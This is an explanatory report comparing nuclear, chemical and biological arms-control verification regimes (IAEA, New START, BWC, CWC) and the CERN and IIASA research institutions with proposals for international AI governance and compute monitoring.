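Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since the February attacks, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power station, in early June and again in mid-September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes the September visit. Inspectors have never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. In mid-November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

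Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half "significant quantities" of 25 kg each. News reports get their figure of ten weapons from this calculation, which assumes that Iran enriched the material further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it cannot verify this or say what happened to the rest.

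The IAEA board waited fifteen months to report Iran to the UN Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that members had repeatedly delayed a report the statute required, to give Iran time to cooperate. The board voted for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Because both can veto Security Council action, Murphy (2026) thought in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the Council was unlikely to do anything concrete. Iran may now leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In late November, the head of its parliament's security committee said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided on one, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

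Inspectors found a breach in Iran, as they had in North Korea, and this time the breach had consequences. Air forces acting outside the treaty attacked Iran, which ended the inspections that might have shown whether the attacks had worked. Iran says that inspectors cannot return until the American military threat is lifted. That may be an excuse, but the Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1946, that anyone who maps a country's nuclear plants is helping to draw up a list of targets. A register of the world's largest data centres would raise the same worry.

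### Rivals who counted each other's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and later 10. Soviet inspectors lived beside a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah and checked what left it, while Americans did the same at a Soviet missile factory. A complete ban is relatively easy to police because a single missile is a violation, as a single unlicensed mine would have been under the Baruch Plan. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

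The treaties on long-range weapons set limits above zero, so inspectors have to count the weapons. START I, signed in 1991, remained in force until 2009. Its successor, New START, followed in 2010. Under New START, each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, and make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

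Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and a serial number for each missile and bomber. They also notified each other of changes between these exchanges. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

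Spot checks like these work because small violations hardly matter. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten random checks would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would drop to about 10%. But a few extra warheads would give a cheating country almost no advantage over an opponent with 1,550. The IAEA has a much harder job because a country's first bomb matters a great deal.

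These checks ended for political reasons, not because the counting method failed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, saying it would not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia also stopped sending data. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but each now had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other did.

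New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did too, but the Trump administration did not take up the offer, mainly because China was outside the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, calls a treaty with only one nuclear power inappropriate in 2026 (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China says the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first.

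China is the third player from the race game. Washington and Moscow had a working bargain for decades while no other country's arsenal came close to theirs in size. Once China's arsenal began to grow, the United States no longer wanted limits that bound only itself and Russia. China was not the only cause, since Russia's suspension of New START had already removed much of the treaty's value. A new treaty now has to satisfy three governments with very different arsenals.

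No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need for talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. President Trump said afterwards that it was hard for anybody with 4,000 weapons to agree to give up half, as Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations are under way.

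The less demanding measures have lasted longer. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and each has a risk reduction centre that is open around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia. These arrangements effectively serve as incident channels, and they have remained in use through the war in Ukraine and after the limits on weapons ended.

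### Chips and weights compared with uranium

When the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed an international body for AI in 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews. Whether the comparison works depends first on what the body would count.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Come only from reactors and enrichment plants | A few firms make them, but in the millions | Costly to create, then almost free |
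| Detectability | Give off radiation and leave traces for years | Large clusters use visible amounts of power, small ones don't | A file that fits on a portable drive |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced chip factory | Takes minutes or hours |
| Civilian use | Small, since most power reactors use weaker fuel | Nearly all of it | The same file serves civilians and armies |

Model weights would not work as a basis for safeguards. Nuclear accounting works because material missing from one place must be somewhere else, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. An agency could make companies guard their weights, but an audit could not show that no copy existed elsewhere.

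Chips would be much easier to monitor, because an agency could track each one from the factory to the data centre and look for gaps in the record. The NPT system's export rules might also work for chips. If the few firms that dominate chipmaking sold only to countries that accepted inspection, most governments would have a strong reason to accept it. For now, that includes China to some extent, because its developers rely heavily on American chips.

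Inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for by counting them. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is useless in a bomb until somebody enriches it much further, which takes months and a specialised plant, but an operator can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within hours.

An agency could adopt 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, as its significant quantity. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in a real training run, so one chip would take about 29,000 days to reach the limit. A thousand would take 29 days and ten thousand would take three. Monthly visits might just catch the smaller cluster, but the larger one would require some form of continuous monitoring. Inspectors would also find little afterwards. The case against Iran began with uranium traces at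 undeclared sites, but a training run leaves no such residue in a building once the owner has removed the machines.

The compute threshold for a dangerous training run would also keep falling. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities since at least 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. For AI, Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in compute needs every two years. At that rate, a dangerous run that needs a thousand chips for a month today would need a hundred in two years and ten in four. Moore says that inspection of plutonium has to grow as the quantity shrinks. If the same is true of AI chips, the agency's work would multiply until it became impractical. Finke adds that those who obey a cap on compute would still make progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models they can train. An agency that counts chips could probably delay dangerous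 AI by years, but it could not offer the permanent control that nuclear inspectors aim for.

### Who would be inspected

An AI agency copied exactly from the IAEA would inspect almost every country except those with the most advanced AI. The United States and China would open a few data centres of their choosing, while other countries would have to open all of theirs. Both might well like this arrangement, because it would keep newcomers out. But it would do nothing about the race between them, and other governments would ask what they were getting in return. Non-nuclear states got reactors and a promise of disarmament in return for accepting inspections. The equivalent for AI would presumably be access to powerful models, which are harder to supply safely than reactor fuel.

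The two leading countries would need something closer to New START to restrain each other. Its serial numbers and exchanged lists would suit data centres fairly well, and its use of covered warheads is a useful precedent for verifying a count without revealing secrets. The Utah plant shows that even Cold War governments could open private factories to a rival's inspectors.

The more a hidden project could achieve, the more thorough inspections would have to be. If AI brings steady economic and military gains, a secret data centre is like a few dozen extra warheads, and occasional spot checks may be enough. If one secret training run could produce a decisive superintelligence, a secret data centre is like a first bomb, and inspectors would have to find every site. People who fear superintelligence most therefore need the strictest inspections, which are currently the hardest to carry out.

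Delay also made the nuclear bargain worse. When Baruch spoke in 1946, one country had the bomb. Three had it when the IAEA was created, twelve years after the first test. By the time the NPT took effect, five had it, and the treaty let all five keep their weapons. If governments wait to create an AI agency until several states have the capability they want to restrict, they will probably have to exempt those states too.

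## The biological and chemical weapons conventions and the policing of dual-use research

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, require every member, including the great powers, to give up the whole class of weapon. Both treaties let members continue research in biology and chemistry, even though these fields include a lot of dual-use research, which can serve medicine or industry but also a weapons programme. Of the two treaties, only the CWC has inspectors, and the reasons for this difference help show which parts of AI research could be policed.

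### A ban that depends on purpose

Both treaties define what they ban by its purpose, a rule called the general-purpose criterion. The BWC prohibits developing, making or keeping microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Under the CWC, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics. The CWC allows a plastics factory to keep a tank of it but bans filling artillery shells with it.

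The criterion keeps the bans from going out of date. The CWC's lists of chemicals did not include the Soviet-designed nerve agents known as Novichoks when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Members added them in 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

Inspectors cannot observe purpose directly. Quantities can indicate it, since a vaccine laboratory may need a vial of anthrax but never a tonne. Neither treaty bans research as such, and the purpose of research is harder to judge because a scientist who makes a germ more infectious may be planning a vaccine or a weapon.

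### The Soviet programme

A BWC member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In the early 1970s there seemed to be little to inspect, because the United States had already announced that it would destroy its biological weapons and no other country admitted to having any.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that secretly worked on weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people, and some of its sites also made real medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only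 after the director of one of its institutes, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped within a few years in a dispute over military sites.

Biopreparat's institutes were easier to find than Iraq's hidden nuclear plants, but their fermenters looked like those of a drug company. Even with a right to visit, inspectors would have struggled to prove what the equipment was for.

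### The American rejection of a verification protocol

In 1995 BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page draft. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would visit a random sample, and members could request an investigation of a suspected breach. More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part backed the draft as the basis for a deal. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

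Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch countries that cheated. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments can list those plants, and any unlisted plant is suspicious. But a government could divert almost any sizeable biological laboratory to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Inspectors would visit a small sample of the sites on an incomplete list, mostly in countries that nobody suspected.

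Mahley's other main objection was that visits would expose secrets. The United States had the largest declared programme of biodefence (research on protection against germ attacks), and Mahley said that declarations broad enough to cover all of it would put security information at risk. A factory's capacity could reveal the size of a company's market, and its layout could reveal why it was efficient. A company that used its right to withhold such details might attract suspicion.

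Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. Under the draft, governments would declare only the most relevant sites, and national surveys had counted 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They thought the draft should be compared with the BWC alone, which left governments relying on patchy voluntary reports, intelligence estimates and the press. They also pointed out that in 1994 the United States had proposed a mandatory system with short-notice visits, and had later negotiated to reduce the number of biodefence sites countries would have to declare. People had also predicted that chemical inspections would compromise company secrets, but this had not happened.

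The reply on company secrets is convincing, at least for visits as mild as those in the draft. The reply on numbers is weaker. A short list makes inspection affordable, but a government planning a weapon would use a laboratory that wasn't on it. Pearson and colleagues expected inspectors to make random visits to about 3.6% of declared sites a year, or one visit to each site every 28 years on average. They expected investigations, which could reach undeclared sites, to be extremely rare.

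An American experiment supports both of Mahley's arguments. Shortly before the speech, a Pentagon agency had a small germ factory built in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether anyone could do this unnoticed. The factory made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. The project became public in September 2001. It suggested that a real weapons plant would be easy to hide, and it was biodefence work that a foreign inspector might mistake for a weapons programme.

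Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only participant to oppose the draft protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the previous administration would probably have made the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have embraced the protocol. A deal was not certain in any case, because some governments still wanted the protocol to end supplier countries' export controls on biological equipment.

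### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, BWC members returned to verification by setting up a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, some of it only informally, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports. They can still reopen any of it until they agree on the whole. Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions, and in August the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding". The last five days of negotiation begin on 7 December 2026.

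Successful talks would create one body for scientific advice and another for technical cooperation, but they would not produce inspections. The review conference in 2027 would set up another working group to discuss verification. Meanwhile, the science is advancing. The chairman opened the August session by citing reports that AI had helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. The difficulty of using germs on a battlefield may have mattered as much.

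### How inspectors check the chemical industry

The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Members declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. For civilian industry, the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains mainly weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Governments declare plants that handle more than a set quantity of these chemicals. They also declare many other plants that make organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

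Pearson and colleagues give the OPCW's inspection plans for 2000:

| Type of plant | Sites open to inspection | Inspections planned | Inspections per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 35 | 25 | 71 |
| Schedule 2 | 178 | 67 | 38 |
| Schedule 3 | 429 | 34 | 8 |
| Other organic chemicals | 5,500 | 6 | 0.1 |

Inspectors concentrated on the few plants that handled the most dangerous chemicals and barely looked at the thousands that might be converted to make weapons. Inspections of these convertible plants began that year, and the programme later grew. By June 2014 inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

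The Chemical Weapons Convention's coverage is still partial. A plant that could make a Schedule 2 chemical but does not is not classed as a Schedule 2 plant, so Mahley's contrast between chemistry and biology was somewhat overstated. Routine inspectors check whether a declaration is accurate but do not search the country for hidden plants.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

Chemical companies could accept the CWC because it did not interfere with their ordinary business. The industry also wanted to repair its reputation, since Western exports had helped Iraq make the poison gas it used in the 1980s. Its trade associations advised the negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections, which gave the industry a chance to change inspection procedures that would have disrupted its plants.

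Members of the treaty also restrict trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a commercial reason to join. When the US Senate hesitated over ratification in 1997, the main American chemical industry association warned that staying out could cost as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty a few days before it took effect.

Companies also needed protection for their secrets. The CWC binds inspectors to confidentiality and limits what they may see on routine visits. For the most intrusive inspections, a procedure called managed access allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and restrict sample tests to chemicals relevant to the treaty. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show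 in another way that it is complying.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Managed access was designed for challenge inspections, which the CWC provides to deal with hidden sites. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, which is 31 of its 41 members. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It can then negotiate over how much they see, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

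No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years but never requested an inspection. Governments have good reason to hesitate, because an accuser may have to reveal intelligence, may face an inspection request in return, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing because the host used the four and a half days before it must admit them to clean up.

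The right may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, but many members have neglected to prepare for its use. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for the inspectors. Members have preferred to ask the OPCW for improvised missions, including several in Syria and one in Britain.

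### Syria's breach

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States had threatened air strikes, then negotiated a plan with Russia for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

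The attacks also continued. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. It was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using them, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes.

Punishment was slow and mostly came from outside the treaty. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, though *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. Syria might have obstructed the inspection, but obstruction would also have been evidence. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, about four years after the attacks that the investigators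 had examined, but this was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

In 2023 the OPCW verified that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, according to UN News' *Syria* (2025). These included the huge American and Russian stockpiles. But Syria still had undeclared weapons. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. The inspectors found some of the hidden weapons in May 2026 and verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, as Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports. Uncovering these weapons took a change of government, much as exposing Biopreparat had taken a defector.

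### Where AI resembles chemistry and where it resembles biology

Large training runs resemble chemical production, since governments could require owners to declare the big data centres that such runs need.

Small-scale AI research is more like biology in being hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That corresponds to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the training limit that Scher and colleagues proposed in their draft treaty. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Weapons biologists have to scale up too, but they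 can use the equipment of an ordinary vaccine factory.

Chemical inspectors can concentrate on sarin because almost nobody needs it. A frontier model has no comparable part that inspectors could single out, so AI is again closer to biology. The general-purpose criterion would cover a government that trained a model to design nerve agents. It would not cover a company that built an uncontrollable system while trying to cure diseases, because the purpose would be peaceful. Rules against losing control therefore have to specify something measurable, such as an amount of compute or a tested ability. They would need constant revision, because no general-purpose criterion would cover what they left out.

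Whether AI companies would consent depends on the rules. They might accept safety inspections in exchange for access to chips and foreign markets, since inspections would let them keep selling their products, as the CWC let chemical companies do. A halt to larger training runs would threaten their main business, and the chemical industry never agreed to anything comparable.

Protecting confidential information would be at least as difficult in AI as in biology. An inspector can test a sample for sarin without learning how a factory makes its products, but an inspector who reads training code may see what the company most wants to hide. Some of the most valuable secrets in AI are ideas short enough to remember, so covering equipment and removing papers would not protect them. Managed access for AI would probably have to prevent human inspectors from seeing the code at all, for instance by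 having software check it and report only violations.

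## CERN, IIASA and proposals for a shared or neutral AI institute

A joint laboratory requires less of governments than an arms treaty. Members pay for research that none would do alone, but they don't have to give up weapons or admit a rival's inspectors. Two Cold War institutions are the usual precedents for a shared AI institute. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, European countries shared machines that were too expensive for any one of them. At the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), outside Vienna, scientists from both blocs worked in the same offices. Both institutions avoided research that was secret or had much military value, which would be hard for a frontier AI institute.

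### How CERN works

Twelve states founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits it to pure and fundamental research and rules out work for military purposes. The full clause (FCDO, 1960) also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

Each member state sends two delegates to the CERN Council, normally a scientist and a government official, and has one vote. The Council approves the research programme and a budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany pays far more than Greece but has the same vote. The payments are a treaty obligation that a new government can't easily cancel, so CERN can plan machines that take decades to build and use.

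CERN's host states, Switzerland and France, agree to stay out of its affairs. CERN is immune from their courts, its premises are inviolable, it has tax exemptions, and it can write its own staff, financial and safety rules (CERN, 2017).

### Why governments paid for it

After the Second World War, European physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could afford to compete with the superpowers alone. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the CAIRNE confederation of European AI laboratories, say CERN's founders wanted to stop this loss of talent and master nuclear science, which they thought necessary for economic recovery and independence.

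CERN's founders pooled research in particle physics, while Britain and France developed reactors and bombs in national programmes. Particle physics needed the largest machines and produced discoveries that nobody could sell or use in weapons, so members lost nothing by sharing the results. Euratom, which six European states set up in 1958, tried to pool research on power reactors. By the late 1960s its joint programme was in crisis, largely because members preferred to support their own reactor industries. Frontier AI is much more like reactors than particle physics because it has commercial and military value.

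CERN is also a weak precedent for cooperation between rivals. Its founding members were all Western European countries except Yugoslavia, although they chose Switzerland as the site to ensure neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. CERN later worked with Russia for decades, but ended their cooperation agreement in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. It kept its ties with Dubna.

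### An institute for both Cold War blocs

The idea for IIASA came from the White House in 1966. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted contacts with the Soviet bloc that might gradually soften its system, and one idea was a joint institute to study problems common to all advanced economies, such as pollution and traffic. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) reconstructs the negotiations over the institute, mostly from American documents. McDonald worked at IIASA and is sympathetic to it, but writes openly about its failures.

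IIASA's field was systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to study large, complicated systems such as an electricity supply or a river basin. The United States was ahead, and both American and Soviet officials thought the Soviet Union could learn from it. The US government could accept sharing its methods because they were civilian and it wanted Soviet managers to adopt them.

A dispute over East Germany's membership nearly prevented an agreement. The Soviet Union wanted East Germany to join, but the United States and West Germany did not recognise it and would not sign a treaty alongside it. The negotiators therefore made IIASA formally non-governmental. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, and governments supplied the money. Twelve of these bodies signed the charter in October 1972. An AI institute could use the same arrangement to include Taiwan, which makes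 most of the world's advanced AI chips but which few governments recognise.

The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of IIASA's budget, and the other members split the rest. An American would be director and a Soviet official would chair the council, where the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. The Americans wanted the institute in London or Paris, close to the scientists they hoped to recruit, while the Soviets preferred Vienna. Austria won partly because it was neutral, but it also offered to restore a palace and to grant tax privileges without the formal intergovernmental treaty that France would have required.

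IIASA dealt with spying by doing no confidential research. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, kept no confidential files and never locked his office. Eastern members and Japan wanted their academies to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a notice that each paper gave only its authors' views. The council also kept the institute away from current political disputes. In 1974 it refused to let Raiffa hold even a summer exercise on models that might help Law of the Sea negotiators.

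### What happened when Washington stopped paying

The Reagan administration wanted to isolate the Soviet Union and cut IIASA's funding from its 1982 budget proposal. It said the research was poor, the Soviet side gave too little in return and the money was needed elsewhere. Congress restored the funds. The administration cut them again for the following year, adding national security as a reason, and Congress left that judgement to the president. A British magazine had accused a senior Soviet employee at IIASA of spying on North Sea oil exploration. The employee denied it and resigned. According to McDonald, people who know the classified evidence still disagree about whether it justified the US withdrawal.

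American membership of IIASA survived because the government did not hold it. The National Academy of Sciences left, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took its place in January 1983. That year it raised $1.15 million, 57% of what the American member owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982, though the Soviet Union had come close to leaving. Britain's Royal Society left, and nobody found the money to replace it. The White House renewed its support around the end of 1989, as the Cold War was ending, and federal money fully covered the American contribution again from 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

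IIASA produced useful science. IIASA (2017) says it was among the first research centres to take up climate change, with a conference in 1978, and that its water pollution study from the 1980s still underlies policy in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union. European governments also shared its model of acid rain when negotiating the cuts in sulphur emissions they agreed in 1994. That is probably the best precedent for AI, because countries on both sides of a dispute accepted the same calculations.

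IIASA did much less for relations between governments. McDonald found little evidence that the understanding scientists gained there systematically reached policymakers in any member country. The institute depended on good relations more than it produced them, although it survived a decade of poor ones. According to IIASA (2026), its members include the Russian Academy of Sciences and Ukraine's national academy, and China is increasing its contribution from 2026.

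### Three aims that share one name

"CERN for AI" has no agreed meaning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) notes disagreement about its form, function and purpose, and sorts the existing descriptions into five concepts. For international coordination, the most important distinction is between building a European competitor to American and Chinese companies, giving researchers public computing power, and studying how to make AI safe. One institute might combine these aims, but they affect a race between states very differently.

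#### A European competitor

The most detailed design for a competitor is *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes one research hub and one to five computing sites, costing €30–35 billion over the first three years. Its argument is mostly about scale. Europe's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of an older generation, while Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million.

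Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the institute would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each has roughly the computing power of five H100 chips. A training run using all of them would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about forty minutes.

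The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes how the institute would run. Part of its research would follow ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives individual programme directors money and wide freedom to fund outside teams. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. A board representing member countries would have final control. Two expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later with less access to sensitive technology. The institute would legally be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private partners.

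Petropoulos and colleagues make trustworthiness the institute's central scientific goal, and a public laboratory might take risks on safety research that companies neglect. But it would have to keep up with those companies, which would make it another competitor in the race game. Its three-year budget also looks modest, at less than half the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. The plan may be good industrial policy for Europe, but nothing in it would slow an American or Chinese developer.

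#### Public computing power

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does, according to Juijn and colleagues. She repeated the comparison in February 2025 while announcing a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. When Swissinfo asked what this meant for Switzerland, which hosts CERN, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference was symbolic and the initiative was normally for EU countries.

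Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. In their view, CERN works because a treaty guarantees it stable public money, no company or single government controls it, and it brings people and equipment together in one place, from which researchers take home what they have learned. Its Council also represents both scientists and governments. A network of supercomputers and a set of research grants have few of these features. They are right that the institutions differ, although the treaty they want would probably take years to negotiate.

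The gigafactories are closer to subsidised businesses than to a laboratory. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* reports that the Commission began selecting consortia in July 2026 for up to seven sites, with the first due to open in mid-2028. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. The Commission could commit only about €1 billion at that point, and the rest of its share depended on the next EU budget. Companies will pay all the running costs and sell computing time, while governments get a share in proportion to their contributions.

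On 2 December 2026 seven countries (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg) launched the European Future AI Initiative. It will be a non-profit research company whose shareholder is a consortium through which the states pool computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock, roughly 3% of the number in the Centre for Future Generations' plan.

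| | CERN | Centre for Future Generations' plan | EU gigafactories | European Future AI Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty organisation | EU Joint Undertaking | Subsidised consortia | Non-profit company owned by a consortium of states |
| Money | Over a billion francs a year, from members | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Over €30 billion, mostly private | Over €1 billion in cash, computing time and services |
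| Sites | One laboratory | One research hub, up to five computing sites | Up to seven | Time on existing public machines |
| Results | Published | Open where members think it safe | Belong to customers | Open science intended, licences undecided |

The initiative will study models of the physical world, new learning methods and scientific uses of AI. Its founders mainly talk about catching up. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, said that Europe should produce the next breakthroughs as well as use them, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. At the same Paris summit, von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reported. Europe is building these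 projects to depend less on the two countries, and has no plan to bring them together.

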